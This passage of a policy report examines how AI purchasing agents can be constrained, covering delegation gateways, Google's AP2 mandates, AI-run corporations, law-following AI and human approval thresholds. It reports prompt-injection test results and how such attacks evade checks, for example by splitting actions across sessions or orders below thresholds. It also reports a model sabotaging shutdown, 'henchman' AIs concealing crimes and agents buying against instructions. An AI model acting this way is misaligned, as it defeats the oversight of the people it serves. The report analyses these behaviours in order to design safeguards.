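The forbidden pair guards against a risk that separate permissions don't cover. The orchestrator is allowed to read the floor plan and to email outsiders, but it could leak the plan by doing both. Once the orchestrator has read the plan, the gateway therefore blocks its emails to outsiders. This would also block a harmless email asking a dealer whether a table fits the room, unless the firm had allowed for it in advance.

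Muruaga calls the damage someone could do their blast radius. Whoever sets up the system gives each resource a number between 0 and 1, and everyone in the chain has a ceiling on the running total. (There are five other ceilings, including one on how many times the task may change hands and one on irreversible actions.) What a party can still reach is:

BRmax(pᵢ) = R(S(pᵢ)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ βmax(pᵢ) − βconsumed(pᵢ)}

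Here pᵢ is the party at position i in the chain, and the two β terms are its ceiling and the amount already used. A party can reach a resource in its scope if the resource's number is no more than what remains of the party's budget. Suppose the orchestrator has used 0.1. The sub-agent inherits that and has 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 left. If the furniture account counts as 0.4 and searching counts as 0, the sub-agent can pay once. That leaves 0.1, so a second payment fails. This prevents the sub-agent from splitting one large order into two small ones, but it would also block a second payment of $12 for missing screws.

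Muruaga proves from these rules that no party in the chain can reach more than the one before it, or BRmax(pᵢ) ⊆ BRmax(pᵢ₋₁). The scope can't grow at a handover, the ceiling can't rise, and the amount used can't fall, so both parts of the formula stay the same or shrink. An attacker who takes over the sub-agent therefore gets only the sub-agent's reach. The theorem applies to a single line of delegation, so copies that spend in parallel also need shared accounts.

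Now the sub-agent asks the payment tool to send shop A $8,000. The gateway checks that:

- the request comes from a known member of the chain;
- the action is in scope, completes no forbidden combination and fits the budget;
- the request belongs to this task and isn't a replay of an old one;
- a person has approved this exact payment, if its score for irreversibility, potential damage and data sensitivity exceeds a threshold;
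- the log is working, because an action that can't be recorded can't go ahead;
- the action fits the purpose that the director declared at the start.

None of these compares $8,000 with $5,000. The amount is a detail of a single permitted action, and Muruaga leaves such details to other tools. If the payment scores high enough to need approval, the director may notice the amount. Otherwise the firm needs a separate check on the amount.

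Muruaga tested the gateway on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which an attacker tries to misdirect the AI. To exclude the effect of the model's own resistance, Muruaga inserted the attacker's request directly after the first legitimate one. Attempts to send data or money out succeeded in 75 to 100 per cent of cases without the gateway, depending on the task area, and in none with it. The success rate fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent for destructive attacks and from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent for manipulation, such as changing a scheduled payment.

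The check took under a millisecond on an idle laptop-class processor, so it can keep pace with an AI, unlike Kolt's human supervisor. But the share of legitimate tasks the AI completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve requests, and by 13.9 when the gateway refused everything that needed approval. In banking, the stricter setting cut completion from 68.8 to 50.0 per cent.

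The gateway's protection also depends on the rules people write for it. On InjecAgent, another set of test attacks, it blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but when Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the list, 39.9 per cent of them succeeded. Of the attacks that aimed at direct harm, 60.4 per cent got through even with the full list, because each needed only one action, which was in scope. Muruaga tested no system in real use, and the gateway doesn't track forbidden combinations across sessions, so an attacker can split one across two. The results are good evidence that a gateway can contain a model that an attacker has taken over, at least when someone has foreseen the attack. They are little evidence about a model that just makes poor choices within its scope, such as buying bad chairs, and Muruaga lists such choices among the problems the design doesn't try to solve.

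### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Payment companies are building their own version of the signed mandate. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. AP2's overview starts from the observation that payment systems assume a person is clicking "buy".

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses a Checkout Mandate for what the AI may buy and a Payment Mandate for how it may pay. Each has an open form, which sets conditions, and a closed form, which covers one particular purchase. If the director wants the AI buyer to shop while she is away, the purchase goes like this:

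1. The AI buyer drafts open mandates from her request, perhaps for eight office chairs and at most $5,000 from the furniture account.
2. A screen that no language model may operate shows her the conditions, and she signs them. The mandates name the AI buyer's public key, so that another program can't use them.
3. The AI buyer chooses chairs, and the dealer signs the resulting order with its price.
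4. The AI buyer signs closed mandates for that order. Each contains a hash of the order, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the order.
5. The company that holds the firm's payment details checks the Payment Mandate against the director's conditions and, if it passes, releases a credential for the payment.
6. The dealer checks the Checkout Mandate in the same way, the payment processor checks that the credential fits the order, and both issue signed receipts.

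An $8,000 order fails at the fifth step. The dealer doesn't need to know about the cap, because the payment company applies it. This addresses the firm's problem under contract law, where a private limit didn't protect it against a dealer who was unaware of the limit. If the director is present, she sees the final order and signs it herself.

In a dispute, anyone with the mandates and receipts can recompute the fingerprints and check that they match. The records show which conditions the director signed, what the dealer offered, what the AI buyer accepted and whether the payment went through. AP2 has no rule for who should bear a loss, and its specification leaves dispute handling to others. It also leaves others to define how one shopping AI delegates to another, so it doesn't yet include the kind of narrowing Muruaga describes.

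### When the AI chooses badly within its limits

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The AI buys it. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the AI provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. This can happen because many websites rely on access tokens that a user approved weeks earlier, and such a token may still allow a purchase when the user has only asked the AI to search.

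If every retailer enforced AP2, this purchase should fail, because the user never signed a mandate to buy. But the specification lets companies use a list of trusted AI providers to decide which signatures to accept, and a retailer that did so would again depend on the provider having understood the task.

A bill before the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, introduced by Senator Mark Warner in July 2026, would require some AI delegates to keep real-time records. It would also have a federal agency identify or develop standards for proving that a user delegated authority. According to Fortune, the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence that runs through all the companies involved.

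*The Agent With Your Credit Card* (2026), a post on the software blog tianpan.co, describes a harder case for AP2. An AI buys a user a direct flight for $380, within every limit she set, but it goes to Denver International when she meant a regional airport. The signatures prove what the AI bought, but not that it was what she meant, and the post argues that "no signature scheme closes" that gap. AP2's overview, by contrast, presents signed proof of intent as "directly addressing the risk of agent error".

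AP2's defenders reply that the records settle who is responsible. Google Cloud gives the example of a user who wanted teal shoes, saw blue ones on the screen and approved them anyway. She is responsible because she signed for blue shoes, and the merchant can prove it. PayPal, which supports the protocol, promises merchants evidence good enough for a dispute and says that consumers gain proof of their intent. Merchants and payment companies have reason to want such evidence. The law firm Hogan Lovells points out that payment providers generally have to reimburse consumers for payments they didn't authorise, which makes it tempting for dishonest customers to say "my agent did it".

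The reply works for the shoes because the user saw them. When the AI shops alone, she has seen only the conditions she signed. If the order breaks one of them, the records help her by showing which company should have rejected it. If the AI turned her request into the wrong conditions and she signed without noticing, the records are evidence against her, unless the provider has kept her original words. If the conditions were right but the AI still chose badly, for example by booking a flight to the wrong airport, the records show that every company did its job and that she authorised the purchase.

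The blog post suggests showing users their conditions before the AI acts, and logging the AI's reasoning from the request to the purchase. The log may be of limited help, because Cheong and colleagues cite research in which models gave plausible explanations that left out what had influenced the answer. Showing users the conditions is more promising, and AP2 lets developers add new kinds of condition as long as they supply a way for software to test them. An airport code or a baggage allowance would be easy to add. But the user has to think of each condition first, and the more she has to write and check, the more of the shopping she does herself.

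## The view that the AI itself must be answerable or law-abiding

A gateway can block an $8,000 order when the mandate's limit is $5,000. It can't detect that the AI buyer lied to the dealer to get a discount, because the resulting order looks like any other. People who hold the third view expect outside checks to miss much misconduct of this kind, so they want the AI itself to have a reason to behave.

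One group of scholars would make AI systems answerable by giving them property that a court can take away. Another group wants developers to design AI systems that refuse to break the law, even if the principal tells them to.

### Which AI did it?

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) includes a story set in 2030 in which a man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends a cluster of small, cheap models to look at nearby access points. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the small models no longer exist. The log shows that some copy of the assistant approved the routing, but nobody claims responsibility for the approval.

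Before a person can be prosecuted or sued for an AI's act, an investigator has to connect the act to whoever set the AI to work. Arbel and colleagues call this *thin identity* and compare it with the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities. Rajagopalan's register would serve the same purpose. Making this connection won't be easy, because anyone who uses an AI has some reason to want its acts to be hard to trace.

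*Thick identity* means picking out the AI actor itself, as a lasting unit with a stable and coherent set of goals. A penalty changes behaviour only if it falls on whatever has the goals. The paper illustrates this with identical twins, Anna and Betty, and a court that punishes Anna whenever Betty does something wrong. The punishment achieves nothing if Betty doesn't care about Anna. It also fails if each twin is content as long as one of them gets her way, because Anna will then happily confess to everything Betty does. In that case the court would have to punish both.

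Copies of an AI buyer might work towards the same goal or compete with each other, and nobody can tell which by counting them. Models from different companies may also work towards one goal. A developer may replace the model, the instructions and the memory one after another, until nothing of the original remains.

### The Wal-Mart comparison

Arbel and colleagues agree that it will often be right to sue the people behind an AI and leave the AI out of it, but they ask the reader to imagine that a Wal-Mart employee goes on a killing spree and the law can hold only Wal-Mart liable. Suing the company makes sense if a manager ordered the killings or ignored obvious warning signs. Usually, though, the company had no way of knowing and can't watch every employee all day. The employee knows his own plans and can easily prevent the killings by not committing them.

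They think the people behind an AI are often in Wal-Mart's position. An AI's goals come from its training data, the rewards used to teach it to behave, further rewards for solving problems, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters during the task. Nobody controls all of these. A careful firm's AI can therefore do something the firm never wanted and couldn't have foreseen, and the firm won't learn from a fine what to do differently.

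The comparison with Wal-Mart fits the firm better than the developer. Wal-Mart doesn't make its employees, whereas a developer makes its model and can retrain it, and a large bill gives it a reason to look for a fix. The argument for making the AI itself answerable therefore depends on cases where the developer is abroad or insolvent, or can't fix the fault despite its best efforts.

### A company that AI systems run

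The AI buyer has nothing to lose, so Arbel and colleagues propose giving it something to lose through the *algorithmic corporation*, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems manage. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Whoever forms one would have to disclose its human owners, and a change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. These rules would provide thin identity by tying the A-corp to its human owners.

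The owner gives an AI manager a secret digital key, which lets it do anything the law allows with the company's assets. The manager can issue tokens with narrower powers to other AIs, such as only looking up prices or spending up to $100. Each act carries a digital certificate, which the other side checks against a public registry. An act is legally the company's if it has a valid certificate, and not otherwise. The company can't disown a certified act by arguing that a sub-agent went beyond its authority.

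Suppose the firm sets up an A-corp with $6,000 to buy its chairs, and the AI manager gives a sub-agent a token for orders up to $5,000. An $8,000 order fails, as it would under AP2, because the dealer's software can check the limit in the registry. The dealer no longer has to guess at apparent authority from job titles and old invoices.

Now suppose the manager places the $8,000 order itself, with the full key. The contract is valid, but the company can't pay all of it. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, so the firm would normally lose its $6,000 and the dealer would bear the remaining $2,000, less whatever the chairs sell for. A court could make the firm pay more if the firm had underfunded the company from the start or had told the manager to place the order. This outcome is better for the firm and worse for the dealer than if a court treated the AI as the firm's equipment.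 A sensible dealer would check the company's finances before shipping.

Much of the technology already exists, and web browsers check certificates in a similar way whenever they open a secure page. Wyoming and Tennessee also recognise organisations that use an algorithm to govern themselves. But Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption of A-corps to be enough, because a pedestrian doesn't choose which AI-driven car hits her, and a money launderer would rather deal with an AI that nobody can identify. They would eventually require AIs that act in public to use A-corps, and require businesses to check the certificates.

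### How assets are meant to produce good behaviour

An AI needs resources to pursue almost any goal, above all the computing power it runs on. Arbel and colleagues call this the resource constraint thesis. If an A-corp holds those resources, a judgment for damages against it leaves its AIs less able to achieve their goals. Damages can therefore deter AIs that feel no fear, provided they recognise that some actions will leave the company poorer and choose others.

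The same dependence gives the manager a reason to be careful about sub-agents. Arbel and colleagues imagine one copy of an assistant that holds an A-corp's key and has to book a flight to Istanbul. A second copy, whose instructions mention Copenhagen, offers to help. If the second copy got the full key, it might spend the money on the wrong flight, and the first couldn't sue, because the law doesn't recognise either of them apart from the company. So the first copy might let the second compare taxi fares, then book a taxi, and give it more power only as it sees more evidence that they share goals. It could even hire an AI with quite different goals for a narrow task, in exchange for the use of a little of the company's computing power.

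Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI. Arbel and colleagues expect selection to correct this, because an A-corp whose AIs work against each other will waste its money and fail. The surviving A-corps will be those whose AIs mostly work toward the same goals. Each will then behave like a single agent with coherent goals, as thick identity requires, without anyone having to inspect the models to find out what those goals are.

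This works for damages only if the company expects a court to catch it. An A-corp that cheats the people it deals with and isn't caught keeps its money and survives too. Selection also works only if some companies fail, and each failure may leave creditors unpaid.

### An agent with interests of its own

Kolt warns about AIs that care about their own money, taking up Oliver's objection that such an AI acquires the conflict of interest that agency law exists to prevent. The present AI buyer may serve its supplier's interests, but it has no bank balance of its own to protect. If the firm puts $20,000 into an A-corp for the year's furniture and asks for the unspent money back in December, a manager that depends on the balance has a reason to find something to spend it on. It also has a reason to hide a mistake that might lead the firm to close the A-corp, whereas a human agent must disclose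 her own breaches.

Arbel and colleagues don't answer Oliver by name. In a footnote they concede that an AI's goals may differ from its owner's, and that the owner might then take out all the money and wind the company up. They suggest that the owner of a successful A-corp might prefer to pay its AIs a kind of salary by letting them use some of the assets for their own goals. Firms manage conflicts with human staff similarly. The rest of their argument supplies another reply, that AI systems already do things their users don't want. On this account, an AI can have its own goals with or without an A-corp, and the A-corp gives a court some means of influencing it.

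That is a fair answer for the dealer and other outsiders, who gain a defendant with money, but it does less for the firm. A firm can sue a disloyal human manager and take her money. It can't sue the AI manager, which has no legal identity outside the company, and if it sues the company, it is suing for money it already owns. It can only withdraw what is left. The firm has little need for the threat of liability if the AI shares its goals, and if the AI doesn't, the A-corp gives it more resources to use against the firm. The proposal therefore seems to protect a principal from its own delegate less well than an ordinary spending limit would.

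### Other objections to the A-corp

Some critics say that penalties work on people because people feel fear and pain, and that software feels neither. Arbel and colleagues reply that their argument is only about behaviour. An AI that switches to another tool when the first is slow or expensive is already responding to costs, and damages are another cost. In their online simulation, language models act differently when the legal payoffs change. This shows that models can take account of a penalty they have just read about, but not that a deployed AI will look after a company's balance for years.

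Another worry is that an AI might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave, and that an A-corp would help it gain that power. Arbel and colleagues answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, in ways that are harder to see. They argue that a lawful way to build up assets makes going rogue less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have a reason to resist an AI that threatened that trade. The last point assumes that the other A-corps wouldn't do better by joining the rogue AI. Arbel and colleagues answer the charge that A-corps could end up owning much of the economy by arguing that the gains from automation may otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments can tax an A-corp.

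The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would ban businesses run by algorithms, arguing that they would mostly be useful for crime. Such companies might also move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues think that control over access to American markets and computing power would limit such moves. But Sonia Farrell Pearson's newsletter *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (2026) describes Argentine president Javier Milei's offer of a "non-human corporation" in which human shareholders are optional. If a corporation had no shareholders, there would be no human for thin identity to identify.

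The newsletter also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who expects an AI chief executive facing bankruptcy to be "willing to do anything to avoid that fate". This complicates the resource constraint thesis, because the more an AI depends on its company's assets, the more it gains by avoiding a judgment, and it can avoid one by concealing the harm as well as by preventing it.

### What the A-corp assumes about goals

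Damages can deter the AI manager only if it has goals that the money would still serve when the damages are due. A lawsuit over the chairs might take a year. If the manager's only goal is to furnish one meeting room, losing money after the chairs arrive won't affect that goal. A firm buying chairs has no obvious reason to want an AI with longer-lasting goals.

The goals also have to match the company's boundaries. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when told to let "the machine" be shut down rather than "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when warned that this was the only copy and would never run again. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. It may equally suggest that the behaviour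 depends on the wording of the prompt, which would be a poor basis for a stable legal actor.

*The Pando Problem*, named after a stand of aspens that share one root system, argues that there is no single obvious answer to what counts as the individual in such a stand, and that AI systems are stranger still. Arbel and colleagues would reply that a court dealing with an A-corp doesn't have to answer that question, because the company is the unit whatever happens inside it. But they admit that an AI instance might care about its own survival apart from the company's. They expect the AIs' goals to converge, mainly by analogy with human firms, but nobody has yet tested this on a working A-corp.

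### Designing an AI to refuse

An A-corp obeys the law because breaking it is expensive. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, think this incentive isn't enough. They use the term "AI henchman" for an AI that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever this serves the principal's interests. A henchman can look law-abiding, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit so that the police won't search the car. It may also suit a criminal better than a human accomplice, because it won't testify in return for a lighter sentence, its memory can disappear, and it might hide its crimes even from the principal, who could then deny knowing about them.

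O'Keefe and colleagues want developers to build AI agents that are loyal only within the law. Suppose a director tells the AI buyer to give the dealer a charity's tax number so that the firm avoids sales tax. An AI henchman would weigh the saving against the risk of an audit, while a law-following AI would refuse even if no one would check. The office manager's duty to obey is also limited to lawful instructions, but her conscience and fear of prosecution give her reasons to respect that limit.

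The proposal mainly concerns government use of AI. In one of the paper's scenarios, a US president secretly orders military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Human officers might refuse. If the AIs obey, a later lawsuit or prosecution may not provide a remedy, because legal immunities often protect the state and its officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, therefore want proof that an AI will obey the law before anyone entrusts it with government power. *Law-Following AI* leaves open whether private uses such as shopping need the same requirement.

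Like agency law, the proposal faces the obstacle that an AI isn't a person. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe 2025) compares telling AIs to follow the law at present to saying "cows should follow the law". O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents *legal actors*, which have duties but need not have rights. They argue that if a knife could perceive that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado 2025) finds an existing legal analogue in Spain. O'Keefe and colleagues also acknowledge the ugly precedent of laws that gave enslaved people duties without rights. They note that people may be tempted to grant AI agents rights once the agents matter enough to the economy.

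Imposing legal duties on AI could support the view that existing law is enough. An employer is vicariously liable only if the employee has committed a tort. If an AI can't breach a duty, it can't commit a tort, so a court can't hold its deployer liable in the same way.

Critics object that an AI has no intentions, and so can't break laws that depend on intention. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an intention may be little more than a plan or disposition to bring something about, which an AI could have without any inner experience. Courts could also choose whichever test best protects the public, without settling the philosophical question. Others fear that duties for AIs would let companies blame their software, as Air Canada tried to do. Proponents reply that developers and principals should have their own duty to ensure their AIs follow the law.

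In an older exchange under the post *Law-Following AI 1*, a critic questions whether laws are worth building into an AI at all, arguing that an AI which follows human preferences will obey any law that is obviously a good idea. The reply is that most people would still rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law, and that the AI need only follow a defined set of rules. O'Keefe and colleagues prioritize basic tort law and the central parts of criminal and constitutional law, and might let an AI take some legal risks.

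That choice of laws matters for the chair order because an $8,000 purchase against a $5,000 cap is not a crime and, in most cases, not a tort. An office manager who makes the purchase breaches her duty under agency law, but an AI buyer would have that duty only if legislatures extended it to AIs. Otherwise, an AI could follow every law on the list and still overspend. Requiring AIs to follow the law protects people whom a principal might use an AI to harm, but it does much less to protect a principal whose AI misunderstands what it was authorized to do.

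Principals may not want law-abiding AI agents, either. O'Keefe and colleagues say that each legal constraint on an agent makes it harder to achieve the principal's goals. They expect some customers to choose "henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals but not bound by law, if developers offer them. They therefore propose holding people liable for using henchmen and requiring proof that an agent is law-abiding before it is deployed in settings such as government. They also consider technical measures to keep henchmen off large computer systems.

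Earlier scholars assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. Language models can already read statutes and reason about them with some reliability, so O'Keefe and colleagues think a general instruction to obey the law is now feasible. But an agent that understands the law may still break it when its principal would gain. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that AI agents won't be disposed to obey in such cases by default, and whether training can make them lastingly obedient is still unproven. If an agent is willing to break the law for its principal, reading statutes well would also help it work out which ones it could safely break.

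## The view that people should keep the power to commit

An AI buyer that cannot place an order cannot overspend, whatever its goals are. People who hold the fourth view would let it search for chairs, compare prices, bargain with dealers and fill in the order form, but would have a person place the order. They then don't have to show that training can make an AI obey the law, or that losing money would deter it.

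In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, conclude that people run more risks as they hand over more control to AI. They reviewed AI products and earlier research with fourteen values in mind, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. A model's mistake early in a long task can spoil the later steps. An AI given access to a bank account to make purchases could also drain it. Steps that each look safe can cause harm together. People also tend to trust a system that is usually right, even when it is wrong.

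The paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy by what the model decides. Applied to the chair purchase, they might look like this:

| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | Rewrites a dealer's description in plain English |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Sorts a dealer's email as a quote or an invoice |
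| Tool call | Which tool to run, and with what inputs | Runs a search for "office chairs" |
| Multi-step agent | Which tools to run, in what order, and when to stop | Searches, compares and orders |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Writes its own program to deal with an unfamiliar order form |

Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the last level. An AI buyer that uses the tools its deployer gave it is at the fourth level, so they don't directly oppose letting it buy. But they think many of the risks rise from level to level, which is a reason to ask which steps a firm should hand over. Placing the order is a natural step to keep back, because a bad comparison only wastes some time until the order gives the dealer a contract.

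The paper doesn't measure how much risk each level adds. Its main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People found the error by comparing different warning systems. A director who approves an order after reading only the AI buyer's own summary has no second system to check that summary against.

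### When a person has to approve

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from a US law firm, similarly advises companies that offer AI buyers to make the AI pause for confirmation before riskier purchases. The reason is that nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so a user can always argue later that she never authorised some detail. She may also have little recourse against her bank. US rules on electronic transfers from consumer accounts presume that she authorised a payment if she gave the AI her payment credentials, even if the payment went beyond what she intended.

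Under the simplest rule, a person approves every purchase. AP2 works this way when the director is present and signs the final order herself. Goodwin describes an AI that books a connecting flight to a traveller's exact specifications but leaves her one hour to clear customs and recheck her bags. She might notice the short connection if she saw the itinerary before paying. Goodwin accepts that reviewing the terms before each purchase would reduce the risk more, but adds that it would make the product less attractive.

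Under a threshold rule, the AI buyer could order a $40 lamp by itself but would need the director's approval for any order over, say, $1,000. Firms already use such rules for their staff. Unlike a hard cap, a threshold still allows large orders the firm wants. Muruaga's gateway also blocked less of the legitimate work when a person could approve requests.

A rule can also depend on the kind of transaction. Goodwin suggests a pause for unusual merchants, atypical amounts and new payment rails, the systems that carry the money. The rail matters because some payments are very hard to undo. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, an article from another US law firm, FBT Gibbons, gives the example of x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase that lets an AI pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. The payment settles instantly, and the customer has no right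 to a chargeback, the procedure for reversing a disputed card payment. A $300 payment through x402 may therefore deserve more attention than a $1,000 card payment. But the connecting flight would pass such a rule if the airline, the price and the card were all ordinary.

The firm can also let the AI buyer negotiate if every proposal it sends states that it is subject to the director's consent. Under US contract law, a proposal isn't an offer if the other side has reason to know that the person making it doesn't intend to be bound until she agrees again. So even if the AI buyer settled the model, the price and a Monday delivery, there would be no contract until the director agreed. The condition also prevents apparent authority, because a dealer who has read it can't reasonably believe that the AI may commit the firm alone.

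But the dealer isn't bound either, and may sell the chairs to someone else while the director is in a meeting. The AI buyer could ask for a signed promise to keep the offer open. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, whose sales rules nearly every US state has adopted, a merchant who makes such a promise can't withdraw the offer for the stated time, up to three months.

All of these rules need software that can stop the AI and reach a person. *The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026), a draft internet standard, proposes a common method for doing this. The draft also covers cases where an AI reaches the limit of what it can do reliably. That might not help the traveller, since an AI that recognised the problem with her connection would probably have chosen another flight.

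### The card networks' rules

Visa released a framework for AI purchases on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026). The framework covers companies that buy for consumers on instructions given in advance. Goodwin reports that such a company must register with Visa, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records. These rules don't require the company to ask the user again before each purchase. Users can choose that protection, since Visa's system lets them preset dollar limits, permitted types of merchant or real-time approval prompts (PYMNTS, *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*).

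Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that technology companies were holding back AI agents that make purchases autonomously, but in July 2026 Visa announced that AI agents had made live purchases from European merchants. Visa says a passkey links each purchase to a verified user and her "explicit instruction". A passkey is a login key that she typically unlocks on her own device with a fingerprint or a code. It is good evidence that the cardholder gave an instruction, but she may not have seen the particular item before the AI paid. PYMNTS's *Visa Debuts Agentic Program to Help Banks Test AI Payments* reports a separate test by the bank Santander in which an AI bought a book without any manual input from the consumer.

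A user who leaves the prompts off may take on more risk than she realises. *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, a newsletter from the software vendor TinyFish, quotes Visa's rules as holding the cardholder responsible "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction".

Mastercard's public transaction rules don't mention AI agents, according to FBT Gibbons, and the company governs them through products such as Agent Pay instead. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* describes a biometric check and explicit authorisation from the consumer before an agent buys. This authorisation could cover a single order or a standing instruction, and the consumer approves every purchase only if each order needs its own authorisation.

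Older card security sometimes requires a person's involvement by accident. Many online payments go through 3-D Secure, which checks for signs that the cardholder is present, such as the device and typing rhythm. A payment from an AI in a data centre looks suspicious, so the bank asks for further proof, often a code sent by text message. FBT Gibbons explains that the AI can't receive the code, so the payment fails. The payment industry is working around this so that legitimate AI purchases go through. Anyone who wants a person to approve those purchases will then have to require approval deliberately.

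### The Legal Context Protocol

The Legal Context Protocol (LCP), launched in June 2026, is an open standard for recording the terms of a purchase by an AI. It gives each set of terms a digital fingerprint and attaches the fingerprint to the payment, so that either side can later prove what the terms were. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reported that LCP "halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off". But the American Arbitration Association, which maintains the standard with a company called Integra Ledger, stresses in *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* that LCP is not a checkpoint and doesn't slow or block a deal.

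The halt comes from a policy that the buyer writes for its own AI. The pre-launch text of the Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* offers advice on this. Reasonable defaults, it suggests, are to bring in a person for:

- any commitment above a set amount;
- a first purchase from a given seller;
- terms under an unfamiliar country's law;
- an unfamiliar body for settling disputes;
- anything else that the AI marks as anomalous.

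The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix A* gives a worked example in which a company lets its purchasing AI sign for commitments below $10,000. The AI finds a service that requires a minimum spend of $25,000 a year. The policy software stops it before it can sign, and the AI signs with its digital key only after a person has read the terms and the dispute clauses and given approval.

The software decides from structured fields, such as the amount and the jurisdiction, so hidden instructions in the seller's terms can't affect its decision. But the advice also allows a "supervisor agent" with greater authority to approve in place of a person. A firm that chose this option would no longer be following the view that people should keep the power to commit, because one AI would be approving another's decision.

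### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, but it covers few purchases. High-risk systems include AI that screens job applicants, marks exams, assesses whether a person is creditworthy or serves as a safety component in certain products. The article would cover an AI delegate that turns down loan applicants for a bank, but not one that orders office chairs.

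Once it takes effect, Article 14 will require developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to approve each decision. It comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 therefore supports the principle that people should stay in control, but it leaves the firm free to let its AI buyer place orders by itself.

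### What approvals cost and what they catch

To judge an order for chairs properly, the director has to check the size, price, delivery date and returns policy, which is much of the work she wanted to delegate. A bargain the AI buyer finds overnight may also be gone by the time she wakes up. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) calls human approval a "well-intentioned speed bump", necessary for now in valuable or complex deals but a source of friction and delay. It also points out that many people barely skim terms before they click to agree, so requiring approval may delay the firm's purchases and add little scrutiny.

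Defenders of this view reply that requiring a person's approval for a few well-chosen purchases can prevent most of the possible loss. Suppose the AI buyer makes 100 purchases in a year, totalling $50,000. Five cost $8,000 each and make up 80 per cent of the value, while the other 95 cost about $105 each. Suppose also that each approval takes six minutes, that 4 per cent of orders are mistakes whatever their size, and that each mistake costs the firm the full price of the order.

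| | No approvals | Approve the five over $1,000 | Approve all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director's time | None | 30 minutes | 10 hours |
| Spending nobody reviews | $50,000 | $10,000 | $0 |
| Expected loss if she catches every mistake she reviews | $2,000 | $400 | $0 |
| Expected loss if she catches half | $2,000 | $1,200 | $1,000 |

If the director catches every mistake, reviewing the five large orders takes half an hour and saves the firm $1,600. Reviewing the small orders as well would save another $400 but take nine and a half more hours, which is about $42 per hour of her time. The case for a threshold is strong even if she is a perfect reviewer, and stronger if a hundred requests would make her careless. How much the five approvals save still depends on whether people catch errors in time.

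The calculation assumes that the firm can lose no more on an order than the order's price. That is roughly true of chairs, but a $60 software subscription may renew every month or come with terms that let the seller use the firm's data. This is a good reason to combine the threshold with approval for new sellers and recurring payments.

Orders may also bunch below the threshold. An AI buyer could split an $8,000 purchase into eight orders of $1,000 to finish its task without waiting for approval, and a dishonest seller who guessed the limit could charge $990. In a response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, King Yew C suggests capping cumulative spending in the mandate as well as each transaction. If the running total also triggered an approval request, the director would see the split order before all of it had gone through.

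The director would still see only the chairs the AI buyer had decided to show her, and a supplier that earns commission might have steered the AI towards one chain's products. For the five large orders, at least, she could ask an unrelated service for a second quote to check the first against.

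## Whether liability, reputation and licences restrain an AI delegate

The view that existing law is enough depends most on whether liability, reputation and licences restrain AI delegates. Making a deployer or developer pay for an $8,000 chair order compensates whoever lost the money, but it keeps the next AI buyer within its limit only if the fear of paying makes somebody take more care. The A-corp also depends on this kind of restraint, because its designers expect the threat of damages to change how its AI managers behave. The case for limits in the payment system, or for a person's approval of each commitment, is stronger if penalties work badly, because a firm would otherwise have less reason to put up with blocked orders and delays.

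### What a penalty has to outweigh

In the simplest economic account, a person refrains from misconduct when

p × S > G

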